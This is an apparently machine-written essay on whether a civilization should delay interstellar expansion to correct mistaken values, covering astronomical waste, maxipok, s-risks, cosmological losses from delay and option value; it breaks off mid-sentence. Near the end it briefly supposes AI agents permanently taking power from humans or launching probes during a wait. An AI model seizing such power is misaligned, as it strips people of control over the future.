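# Waiting or expanding when mistaken values could make the future worse than nothing

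## The choice between expanding now and expanding later

The ethics of space expansion concerns whether a civilization should spread beyond its own planetary system, and if so, when and under what values. Once a civilization can reach other stars, it can expand immediately, guided by whatever it then believes to be good, or wait and first try to settle what it values. If it waits, it may expand later with better, worse, or unchanged values, or it may never expand.

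Philosophers came to this question mostly through work on human extinction. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how much value delaying space settlement would lose and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Toby Ord, also at Oxford, later recommended a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work through the hard moral questions before spreading to the stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, takes up Ord's idea and warns that aiming for large-scale expansion now risks squandering vast resources on "misguided morals". It puts the chance that humanity gets through the necessary steps, which include working out what consciousness is and finding a unified theory of morality, at roughly 10 to 30 percent. This personal guess makes a launch under present values look reckless, but it also means that a civilization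 could wait a very long time and still get the answer wrong. The philosopher Émile Torres has fewer doubts about waiting and holds that the longer the delay, the better, a position that Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out and disputes.

### Why a launch is hard to call back

"Launch" here means starting an expansion to other stars that nobody can practically recall, which excludes many interstellar projects. Breakthrough Starshot, one of the mission concepts in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), would use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes toward Alpha Centauri. The venture would end there because the probes would not build anything on arrival.

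Once self-replicating probes are launched, they can keep spreading without funding or approval from home. Such a probe, often called a von Neumann probe, lands somewhere, mines what it finds, builds copies of itself and sends them on. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), this continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If half of all probes perish and each survivor builds three new ones, each generation is 50% larger than the last. The physicist Frank Tipler calculated in 1980 that such probes could search the whole Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, depending on their speed. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* reports that result along with Tipler's worry that the controlling program might "go into business for itself". Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that for a star-spanning civilization,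 even a launch toward the entire reachable universe is a relatively simple task.

If the people who launched the probes later change their minds, chasing them would probably fail. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) considers mutated probes that prey on ordinary ones. The predators struggle to catch their prey because both kinds have the same top speed and the prey is always heading outward. A fleet sent to undo a launch would have the same trouble. A radio message could overtake the probes because it travels at the speed of light. If the probes move at half that speed and have a thousand years' start, an order to stop would reach the leaders after another thousand years. If they move at 99 percent of light speed, it would take 99,000 years. But the order would work only on machines built to obey it, and settlers who have come to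 like where they live could refuse it.

Settlers pose a separate problem because they may be hard to govern or dislodge. JordanStone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that a galaxy full of independent actors, with long communication lags between them, is very hard to govern, and that any system able to govern it may have to be in place before the first departure. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, adds that a group holding a star system could perhaps defend it even against a much richer attacker, because of the distances, the difficulty of hitting a target light-years away, and the defender's option of threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, whoever arrives first may keep the star system, and the values they brought, indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points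 out that rushed and uncoordinated settlement would also make it harder to agree on a pause for reflection.

Engineers might be able to design around some of these risks. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes at all, since a mutation could turn them into a kind of cancer that converts the Galaxy's matter into more probes. Tipler replied that designers can build in checks so strict that a miscopied probe never functions, and that a simple checksum might be enough. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) finds this persuasive. Such checks address mutation but not a mistake in the original instructions, which they may even make worse by ensuring that every probe copies it exactly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes the more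 useful suggestion that a civilization could forbid open-ended replication and still send probes that copy themselves a limited number of times, or not at all. An expedition with a working limit of that kind does not count as a launch in the sense used here. A civilization could therefore send some probes now and postpone the decision about unlimited expansion, provided the limit holds for as long as the machines last.

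*The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) describes a recent model by the astronomer David Kipping that reduces the spread of probes between galaxies to three quantities: the rate at which probes take over new galaxies, the speed at which they travel, and the date at which they first appear. Waiting delays that date. A civilization that waits also hopes to change the values its probes carry, which the model does not include.

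### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", estimates how many potential lives we lose by delaying space settlement. Stars are already burning, and almost none of their energy benefits anyone. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If settlers could support ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at a time. With lives of about a century, we would lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives for each second of delay. Bostrom then supposes that computers running on the output of whole stars could host human minds, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

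In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom advises utilitarians to maximize the probability that colonization eventually happens, and to worry about the date only when that probability is not at stake. Philosophical Disquisitions instead presents him as arguing for settlement as soon as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people today could cause or prevent probably runs to years or decades. If a settled region would yield value at a steady rate for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose one percent of the total. Raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord's later estimate of the yearly loss, about one part in five billion, would make the acceptable delay even longer.

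Delay is much worse on views that centre on people now alive, since those people may die before any of the benefits arrive. The comparison here between launching and waiting assumes instead that value counts equally whenever it occurs.

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the lives would be good ones. Bostrom considers this assumption undemanding, because most people already think that present human lives are typically worth living, and a civilization able to colonize a supercluster would very likely be able to provide at least the minimum that a worthwhile life requires. That seems right about what such a civilization could do, but it gives less reason to think that the civilization would provide this minimum for every being its expansion brings into existence, including those it does not think of as having lives.

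The assumption that any expansion would be good leaves three possible outcomes, which are a good expansion soon, a good expansion late, and no expansion. The worst of these is no expansion, which is worth zero. If some expansions are worse than none, the case for putting safety before speed becomes even stronger. But Bostrom's formula for safety fails, because "the probability that colonization eventually happens" now includes the probability of colonizations that ought never to happen.

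### What maxipok leaves unranked

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome" when pursuing the impartial good. An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as intelligent life from Earth either dying out early or surviving but permanently losing most of its potential. Maxipok counts a civilization whose star systems hold nothing but misery as a failure, because such a civilization has destroyed its potential. But it also counts a quiet extinction as a failure, and it gives no way to rank the two.

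Counting a future of vast suffering as worse than an empty one can change which plan one ought to choose. Suppose one plan has a 90 percent chance of a good future and a 10 percent chance of an empty one, while another has a 92 percent chance of the same good future and an 8 percent chance of vast suffering. Under maxipok, the second plan is better because it has the higher chance of a good future. But if the good future counts as 1, the empty one as 0, and the suffering is as bad as the good future is good, the first plan has an expected value of 0.90 and the second only 0.84. The first plan has the higher expected value whenever the suffering is more than a quarter as bad as the good future is good.

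In a paper, Forethought criticizes maxipok on different grounds. In its leading example, the world's governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero but would entrench authoritarian rule and make all future civilization 5 percent less valuable. Under maxipok, they should form it, even though a 99 percent chance of a future at full value is better than a certain future at 95 percent of that value. Forethought concludes that maxipok makes sense only if futures fall into two clusters, one near zero value and one very good, with little in between, and no one can move outcomes out of the clusters.

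The paper also splits the gain from an action into two parts, a better chance of avoiding catastrophe and a better future if catastrophe is avoided. These add up to the whole gain only if all catastrophes have the same value, which can then be set to zero. For the choice about launching, this assumption is the part of the scheme that most needs fixing. Forethought itself gives a counterexample, "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support an enormous number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. The paper suggests that ten times as many such beings would plausibly make the outcome ten times as bad, and that making it bigger would always make it worse. *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument by MacAskill and Assadi, observes that if there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, then preventing extinction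 could generally make the future worse. Few people accept the limit on goodness without reservations, but some futures would be worse than an empty one even without that limit.

### Below zero

Calling a future "worse than nothing" requires a zero point, which here is the value of a universe without the expansion's effects. If only the welfare of sentient beings matters, an expansion consisting entirely of unfeeling machines that turn asteroids into more machines, and that leaves nobody better or worse off, has zero value. If it also created one mind in lasting agony, and nothing good to offset that, its value would be negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use much the same baseline in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* when they compare a future in which humanity colonizes space with one in which space stays empty. They later drop the assumption that space would stay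 empty, since some other civilization might fill it. That would change what a civilization can expect if it stays at home, but it would not change the zero point.

A value error is a mistake about what is good that a civilization holds when it starts expanding and carries wherever it goes. Suppose a civilization loves wilderness and seeds every suitable planet with forests and animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists this among the ways vast suffering could come about, if the settlers give no thought to the animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that most animals of small species live very briefly and die painfully. The seeding is an error only if wild lives are bad on balance, which is uncertain. If they are bad, the settlers would have spread the harm to every planet they reached while believing they were doing something beautiful. Other value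 errors only waste resources. Forethought imagines people who use their share of the cosmos to build endless temples to a favoured god, which would forfeit nearly all the possible value but, as far as anyone can tell, hurt nobody.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines this as severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The talk gives an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician wants the uploaded copy of a woman's mind to run a smart home. When the copy refuses, he speeds up its time so that it endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. This is cruel, but too small in scale to be an s-risk. Treating an enormous population of uploaded minds the same way would be one, and that could happen without anyone wanting them to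 suffer, since the technician only wants the house to run.

An s-risk can come true in a future that is still better than nothing. The same talk describes a hypothetical universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. This universe contains suffering on an astronomical scale, but people who weigh suffering and happiness differently will disagree about whether it is better or worse than nothing.

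Delaying expansion loses a small fraction of the value that a good expansion could bring. Expanding with mistaken values can lose all of that value and also cause harm, which grows with every copy of the error, and nobody can recall the copies. Waiting therefore seems almost always right, but a civilization's values may get worse while it waits, and there is some chance that it will not survive the delay.

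## What a year of delay costs

Waiting has a downside because the universe's expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds groups of galaxies together, but the space between the groups keeps stretching. Most cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills empty space. In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, dark energy never thins out, and in the long run the distance between any two groups doubles every 12 billion years.

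Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far a civilization could get in such a universe. He uses a map that grows along with space, so that each galaxy stays in roughly the same place on it. Light slows down on this map. Once space has doubled in size, a year of travel covers only half a light year on the map. The distance covered each year shrinks so fast that light leaving Earth today will never get farther than 16.5 billion light years on the map, even given infinite time. Everything within that radius is the affectable universe, the part of space that something leaving Earth now could ever reach.

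Waiting a year shrinks the radius of the affectable universe, about 16.5 billion light years, by about one light year, because light that leaves a year later misses the first year of travel. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so it shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord gives as about one part in 5 billion. Ord calculates that the affectable universe holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, rounded up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, so about 3 galaxies go out of reach each year. The galaxies themselves are unaffected, but a ship that leaves a year late can no longer reach the most distant ones. It arrives more than a year late at the others outside our own group, because space has expanded in the meantime.

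Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and other calculations put it at about the same distance. *Cosmological horizons* (2025) puts it at 16.59 billion light years, give or take 0.18 billion. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies astronomers can now observe are still within reach.

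### Longer waits

Ord's table extends the calculation to waits of up to 150 billion years:

| Length of the wait | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

A civilization that delays expanding loses the first 1 percent of the galaxies it could reach after about 50 million years. For waits much shorter than a billion years, the loss is close to proportional, so doubling the wait roughly doubles the loss. After 150 billion years, a civilization could no longer leave the Local Group (the Milky Way and its near neighbours) and would have 55 reachable galaxies left out of 20 billion.

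These percentages hardly depend on how fast the ships are. A ship that maintains a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far as light, so it can reach a thousandth as many galaxies, or around 20 million. A year's delay shortens light's reach by one light year and the ship's by a tenth of a light year, which is the same fraction of each. The slower civilization loses only about one galaxy for every three centuries of delay, but each year it still loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies it could have reached.

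This calculation works for speeds down to about 2 percent of light speed. Slower ships can't travel far enough for the galaxies within their range to count as evenly spread, so the result depends on which galaxies are nearby. Below about 0.2 percent, ships may never leave the Milky Way. The calculation also assumes a constant speed, but the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. To counter this, Ord suggests continuous thrust, or many short stages with a new push at the start of each.

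### Absolute and relative loss

Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. That sounds alarming, as does Bostrom's count of the lives lost each second, because both are absolute figures. As a share of the total, the same yearly loss is one part in 5 billion, which sounds negligible. Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative figure is what matters, and that humanity therefore has no need for a "grand strategy of haste".

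The size of the affectable universe makes the absolute loss from delay enormous, but it also makes even a tiny improvement in the odds of settling it very valuable. Suppose a year of preparation raises the chance of settling all 20 billion galaxies by one in 5 billion. For anyone who maximizes expected value, that increase is worth as much as 4 galaxies for certain, slightly more than the year of delay loses.

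This reasoning holds for ethical views in which value is roughly proportional to resources, so that the last galaxy settled adds as much as the first, and in which a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. If each extra galaxy adds less than the one before, delay matters even less. For example, if value rises with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, a year of waiting reduces it by about one part in 120 billion.

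Giving up the other condition has a much larger effect. For someone who discounts the future by only one part in a million per year, a year's delay is about 5,000 times as bad as the loss of the galaxies, because everything the expansion achieves comes a year later and counts for a millionth less. Most philosophers who write about the far future reject this kind of discounting, but the conclusion that delay does little harm depends heavily on their being right. The proportion lost also matters less to someone who thinks that each life that never begins is a wrong that better lives elsewhere cannot make up for. On that view, the absolute number of such lives matters in itself, although it is then hard to see how any choice about the future could be acceptable.

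### What would repay 10,000 years

A civilization that waits 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have had writing, loses 10,000 parts in 5 billion. That is 2 parts in a million, or about 30,000 galaxies.

Ord names three improvements that could make up for a delay: faster ships, a higher chance of success, and better use of each galaxy. If only the use of each galaxy improves, each must yield 2 parts in a million more value. For people who already live well, that is like gaining one extra minute of good life each year. If only the chance of success improves, a 50 percent chance must rise to 50.0001 percent.

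Speed needs to rise by only a third of the proportional gain Ord asks for in all three, because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the speed. Ships that would have travelled at half the speed of light would have to go about 100 metres per second faster.

Spending ten thousand years on moral questions would surely be worthwhile if it noticeably improved the result. But small losses count as much as small gains. If the wait lowered the chance of success by 2 parts in a million, through extinction or the arrival of rivals, that would do as much damage as losing all the galaxies that recede out of reach in that time.

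Ord concludes that waiting millions or even tens of millions of years may not matter much in proportion. A delay of a billion years is harder to justify because it loses about 20 percent of the galaxies. To break even, the civilization would need a chance of success or a value per galaxy 25 percent higher than before, or ships 8 percent faster.

### Stars burning unused

Bostrom's figure is a loss of 1 percent for every 10 million years of delay, five times Ord's rate of 1 percent for every 50 million, because the two measure different losses. Ord counts galaxies that go out of reach, while Bostrom's figure fits a region that stays in reach but is useful for only about a billion years, until its stars burn out.

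Both losses can occur together. Each year of delay would then lose one part in 5 billion to receding galaxies and one part in a billion to wasted starlight, or 1.2 parts in a billion in total. Over 10,000 years, the loss would be 12 parts in a million, instead of 2 from the receding galaxies alone. This is still very little, and it is probably an overestimate, because it assumes a useful life of only a billion years for the starlight. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new ones will keep forming for at least a trillion.

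An EA Forum page on astronomical waste makes a rougher estimate. The universe has lasted for about 10 billion years, so we should not expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value per year, and the page finds this consistent with the observed rates of expansion and burning. The estimate is too low as an exact total, since Ord's figure for the receding galaxies alone is twice as high, but it is about the right order of magnitude and comes from a separate line of reasoning.

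Wasted starlight may hardly matter to a civilization with better sources of energy. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light over their whole lives. Matter that falls into a black hole through the hot disk around it releases 5.7 percent of its mass as light, so a civilization able to exploit this could get more than fifty times as much energy from a star's matter as the star itself ever releases. Even if all the stars gave off all their light within the next 10 billion years, much faster than they really will, such a civilization would lose less than 2 parts in a trillion per year to unused starlight, about a hundredth of what it loses to receding galaxies. Nobody knows how to build a black hole power plant, and if that is impossible, Bostrom's figure is the better guide.

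Using the resources late might even allow more computation. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the background radiation will be a trillionth as warm as it is now, and a given store of energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may not work reliably in such cold, and Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether the strategy is useful at all. Even if it works, it gives no reason to delay departure, because the ships must still get to other galaxies before those galaxies go out of reach.

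### If dark energy is fading

The event horizon, which limits how far light can travel from here, depends on how space will expand in the future. The figure of 16.5 billion light years assumes that dark energy stays constant, but recent measurements have put that in doubt. In March 2025, researchers presented an analysis of the first three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the universe from a telescope in Arizona. The analysis suggests that dark energy is weakening, so the expansion is still accelerating, but less strongly than before.

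Cosmologists disagree about whether to believe this result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it. Schilling also quotes the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is more confident that the team has misinterpreted its data than the team is that the result is not a fluke.

The evidence for changing dark energy has weakened since 2025. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that the strongest combination of data once differed from constant dark energy by 4.2 standard deviations, and that better analyses of exploding stars have reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4. Physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery. By one analysis, 3.2 corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy, and Lahav and Shah return the Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis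 of data from the South Pole Telescope, finds that two of the three main collections of exploding stars now favour changing dark energy by less than 3 standard deviations when combined with the other measurements.

If dark energy is fading, the loss from delay could be very different. In Lahav and Shah's version, matter becomes dominant again in about 6 billion years, and the universe keeps expanding forever at a rate that declines towards zero. In *Relaxation Dark Energy*, Tasinato (2026) studies a model in which dark energy eventually thins out just as matter does. The expansion then stops accelerating and the universe has no event horizon, so no galaxy would be permanently out of reach and the loss that Ord calculated would disappear. Tasinato calls the end of acceleration a conditional extrapolation, since it depends on the model's assumed law holding far beyond the period astronomers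 can observe.

Ord also considers a future without a horizon, and doubts that it would bring unlimited resources. Most matter may well decay before any ship could reach it, and an expanding civilization would eventually run into others.

Some models would instead imply a deadline. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits the data with a form of dark energy that eventually lets gravity pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. That universe would last 33.3 billion years, of which nearly 20 billion remain. Lahav and Shah say that the data do not favour the collapsing models they consider. They expect the Vera Rubin Observatory to find about a hundred times as many exploding stars as all earlier surveys combined. If the best estimates stay roughly where they are, the observatory's first three years of data would probably establish that dark energy is changing. By Ord's figure, a civilization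 that waited three years for the answer would lose less than one part in a billion.

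## The comparison when a mistaken expansion can be worse than nothing

The case for a 10,000-year wait has so far counted a failed expansion as worth zero. Surprisingly, letting failure be far worse than zero hardly changes that case until the possible harm is large enough to make launching worse in expectation than never launching. Beyond that point, waiting should be compared with never launching instead of with launching now.

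A small model makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration, with arbitrary probabilities, and does not come from the literature. A launch yields a good expansion worth B with probability p. With probability q it yields an expansion that is worse than nothing and does harm of size W. Otherwise the result is close to zero, like a cosmos full of temples that nobody suffers for. The expected value of launching now is

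E = pB − qW

Waiting multiplies all of this by (1 − d), where d is the fraction lost over the whole wait. The harm shrinks along with the good, because a mistaken expansion that leaves later also reaches fewer galaxies. In return, the civilization may find some of its mistakes. Let Δq be the amount by which the wait lowers the chance of the bad expansion, and suppose, pessimistically, that avoiding a bad expansion only ever leads to a worthless one. Waiting is then worth

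(1 − d)(E + ΔqW)

This is more than E whenever

Δq > dE / ((1 − d)W)

Waiting loses a fraction d of the launch's value E, and it gains W for each unit of probability that it moves from the bad outcome to an outcome worth zero.

If p = 0.5, q = 0.1, and B and W both equal 1, a bad expansion is as far below nothing as a good one is above it, and E is 0.4. For a 10,000-year wait, d is 0.000002, and the break-even value of Δq is about 8 in 10 million. The wait therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of a bad expansion from 10 percent to 9.99992 percent.

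If the worst case were worth zero, E would be 0.5, and the threshold would return to the earlier figure, a rise of about 1 in a million in the chance of a good expansion. Waiting was already strongly favored at that threshold, and counting the harm lowers it by only a fifth.

Changing the assumptions about harm makes little difference. If every avoided disaster became a good expansion, avoiding each one would gain B + W, and the threshold would halve to 4 in 10 million. If the harm did not shrink with delay, perhaps because all of it happened in the nearest galaxies, the threshold would rise to 1 in a million.

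### When launching is a bad bet

In the break-even formula, a larger harm (W) makes each avoided disaster worth more and also reduces E, so delay destroys less value. The table changes only W and keeps p, q, B and the 10,000-year wait as before.

| Harm (W) | Value of launching now (E) | Fall in q needed for waiting to beat launching now | Fall in q needed for launching later to beat never launching |
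|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| 1 | 0.4 | 8 in 10 million | none |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5 in 100 million | none |
| 5 | 0 | any fall at all | any fall at all |
| 10 | −0.5 | none | 5 percentage points |
| 100 | −9.5 | none | 9.5 percentage points |

When W is 10, delay raises the expected value, because a launch that does more harm than good on average does less harm if it reaches fewer galaxies. If the civilization waits 10,000 years, learns nothing, and launches with the same odds, the expected value rises from −0.5 to −0.499999. Waiting would be better even if q had risen by almost 1 in 10 million in the meantime.

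Never launching would be better than launching either now or in 10,000 years. By the same arithmetic, waiting 10 billion years, which puts about 80 percent of the galaxies out of reach, would raise the expected value to −0.1, and never launching would raise it to zero. The break-even formula does not show this because it only compares launching later with launching now.

Waiting beats never launching only if it makes E positive, which requires q to fall below pB/W. With W at 10, q must fall from 10 percent to below 5 percent, so waiting must remove more than half the risk before a launch is worth making. When the stakes were equal, waiting was justified even if it reduced the risk only slightly.

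The expected value of launching changes sign where W/B equals p/q. If a good expansion is five times as likely as a bad one, launching is a bad bet when the bad one is more than five times as bad as the good one is good. If the good one is 500 times as likely, that threshold rises to 500. People disagree widely about all of these quantities, so they can easily disagree about whether the expected value is positive or negative.

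### The option to decline

So far we have assumed that the civilization launches at the end of its wait, whatever it has learned. It could instead use what it has learned to decide whether to launch or stay at home. A civilization that launches now gives up that choice, because it can't call the ships back.

In the 1970s, economists worked out what such a choice is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that people can develop now or later but cannot return to its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris whose construction would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain benefit with its average and build if the total is positive. Henry proved that this method leads planners to make irreversible decisions more often than they should,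 even if they are indifferent to risk.

The error is easiest to see in the two-period version in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If the land stays wild in the first period, the planner learns the true benefits at the start of the second and can then choose the best option. A planner who uses averages has in effect already made the second decision without that information. Fisher remarks that this may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it.

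The option value is the average value of the best choice in each possible case, minus the value of the single choice that is best on average. It can be zero but never negative, because a planner who learns the truth can still do what they would have done without it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more as three ingredients of option value. Without the opportunity to learn more, waiting keeps the choice open but leaves nobody better placed to make it.

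Suppose a civilization learns while it waits exactly how its expansion would turn out. It launches in the good case, which has a probability of 0.5 and is worth 1, and doesn't launch in the bad case. The worthless case adds nothing whether it launches or not. Waiting is then worth 0.5, minus one millionth for the delay. Launching now is worth 0.4 if W is 1, and −0.5 if W is 10.

In symbols, and leaving out the tiny cost of delay, the option value is

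pB − max(E, 0)

which equals whichever is smaller, pB or qW. At equal stakes it is 0.1. With W at 10 it is 0.5, because a civilization that could learn nothing would do best to stay at home and get zero. Raising W to 100 would leave the option value at 0.5. While launching is a good bet, learning pays by preventing disasters. Once launching is a bad bet, learning pays by making it safe to go ahead with good expansions that the civilization would otherwise have to give up.

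### When to stop waiting

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) tries to explain why business investment collapses in recessions. His rule is that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of waiting one more period is greater than the chance that the period will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

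If 10,000 years of study would reveal everything, the delay would lose dpB, or one part in a million of the value of a good expansion. It would prevent an expected loss of qW, which at equal stakes is a tenth of that value, or 100,000 times as much as the delay loses. Launching at once would be right only if the chance of a bad expansion were below one in a million, or if the good expansion were worth more than 100,000 times the harm of the bad one.

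A very attractive launch can therefore still be worth postponing. Bernanke notes that an investor may be right to start a project with a small expected profit and put off one with an enormous expected profit, if waiting could bring more bad news about the second. If B were 1,000 and W only 1, launching now would be worth almost 500. Waiting would lose 0.001 in value but prevent 0.1 in expected harm, so the civilization should still find out before launching.

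The rule also applies to each additional year of waiting. At equal stakes, another year of study is worthwhile if it has more than about an 8 in 100 billion chance of exposing a disaster that the civilization then calls off. That threshold is extremely low, but an inquiry that has permanently stalled would not meet it. In Bernanke's model, an investor has no reason to hold back because of uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon. If no amount of thought could settle whether the lives of wild animals are bad on balance, waiting to settle it would be pointless. But a civilization that expected spreading them to do more harm than good would still have a reason not to launch.

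*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and the model can too. This addresses the possible objection that few decisions are completely irreversible. If a civilization could recall nine out of ten bad launches before they did any damage, launching now would leave a 1 percent chance of disaster. At equal stakes, preventing that by learning first is worth 0.01, which is still 10,000 times the value lost by delaying. Launching now would be better only if recall failed for fewer than one in 100,000 bad launches.

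The post also treats delay as preserving the option to act later only to a degree, since a civilization that waits could miss the moment to act or die out before it chooses.

### Imperfect learning

A civilization that studies ethics before expanding would probably still approve some disastrous launches and reject some good ones. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the bad launches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. At equal stakes, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.43, compared with 0.4 from launching now and 0.5 if the study made no errors.

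If the inquiry wrongly flagged 20 percent of the good launches as bad, following it would yield only 0.38. Good launches are five times as common as bad ones in this example, so most of the warnings would be false alarms. The civilization would do better to launch whatever the inquiry found, so the inquiry would have no value.

With W at 10, the same inquiry becomes valuable. Following it has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, compared with zero for staying at home, which is what the civilization would do without it. False alarms now matter less, because they only stop launches that an uninformed civilization would not have made, and missed disasters matter much more. If the inquiry caught only half of them, launching whenever it approved would have an expected value of −0.6, and the civilization should stay at home even after a favourable verdict. So when the possible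 harm is large, finding nothing wrong is a good reason to launch only if the inquiry was likely to find any problem that existed.

Learning also tends to slow down. In one of Bernanke's examples, an investor's estimate of the chance of success is like the share of white marbles in an urn. Each observation adds one marble, white for good news and black for bad. The next marble changes the share noticeably when the urn holds ten, but hardly at all when it holds ten thousand. If moral inquiry is like this, we would learn far more in the early centuries of a wait than in the later ones. Even the later centuries might meet the threshold of 8 in 100 billion per year, provided the inquiry was still making some progress.

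### Whether anyone would use the option

The option value of waiting depends on whether those in charge at the end of the wait would care if expansion would be a disaster, and would stay at home if so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt this, although they think preventing extinction is good in expectation. They consider the argument that humanity should survive because its descendants could later decide not to settle space, but concede that this option fails "in the cases where it is most needed".

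The option would be useful only if descendants had good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and the will to give it up despite strong economic incentives. They would also need enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to go, which would be hard. If a hundred groups could each launch independently, and each had a 99 percent chance of declining a harmful launch, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one would launch.

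People who met all these conditions would probably have expanded fairly decently anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from agents who are indifferent or malicious, and such agents would not hold back.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, takes the same view and quotes two writers who argue for it. Lukas Gloor observes that if careful and modest altruists end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been averted. Gloor worries that things may unexpectedly pass a point of no return before compassionate people have any say. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, argues that futures with vast suffering tend to be ones in which typical human values have lost control. DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen. People might start settling space before they have reflected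 together for long enough, and the distances would then make it hard to coordinate, or AI agents might permanently take power from humans.

As a commenter on the forum post points out, these arguments are about whether the option is a reason to prevent extinction. They apply less directly to the choice between launching and waiting. DiGiovanni's worry about premature settlement is a reason to wait, since it implies that the option is lost once the ships have left. AI agents remain a danger, because they could take power during the wait and launch whatever they liked.

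How much the objection matters also depends on why an expansion would be bad. The settlers who love wilderness might stop seeding planets if they learned most animals were miserable. The technician in *Black Mirror* already knows he is tormenting the uploaded mind, so a discovery in ethics might not change his behaviour. More generally, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the option is worth more if the main doubt is about which values are right, and worth nothing if the main doubt is whether future agents will be altruistic at all.

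Waiting is therefore best suited to fixing problems like a value error. The people who find the mistake need not agree with their ancestors about everything. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that successors who also care about other things might still promote present values better than people today would, because they know so much more.

### How much of the gain survives

Let s be the share of the expected harm that the people in charge would discover and prevent. Ignoring the tiny loss from delay, waiting is worth E + sqW. The value of s depends on how those people would behave in the cases that would otherwise end in disaster. It is close to zero if careless people run nearly all the disastrous futures, even if careful people run most futures overall.

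Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example with made-up numbers from which one can work out a value for s. It has four equally likely cases, depending on who controls the future and which moral view turns out to be right:

| Moral view that turns out to be right | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things comes first | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good things counts too | −5 | 100 |

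The average is −3.75. Good agents who discovered that preventing bad things comes first would stay at home, which would turn the −10 into zero and raise the average to −1.25, still below zero. The indifferent agents would carry on as before. Staying at home would remove 10 of the 115 units of harm in the table, or about 9 percent.

The option not to settle space is worth more in their own model. It is worth 0.07 when the value of the future has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If that value follows a bell curve centred on zero, being able to decline every bad expansion would be worth about 0.22, so the option in the model provides about a third of that gain.

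Putting both shares into the launch example gives these values for waiting:

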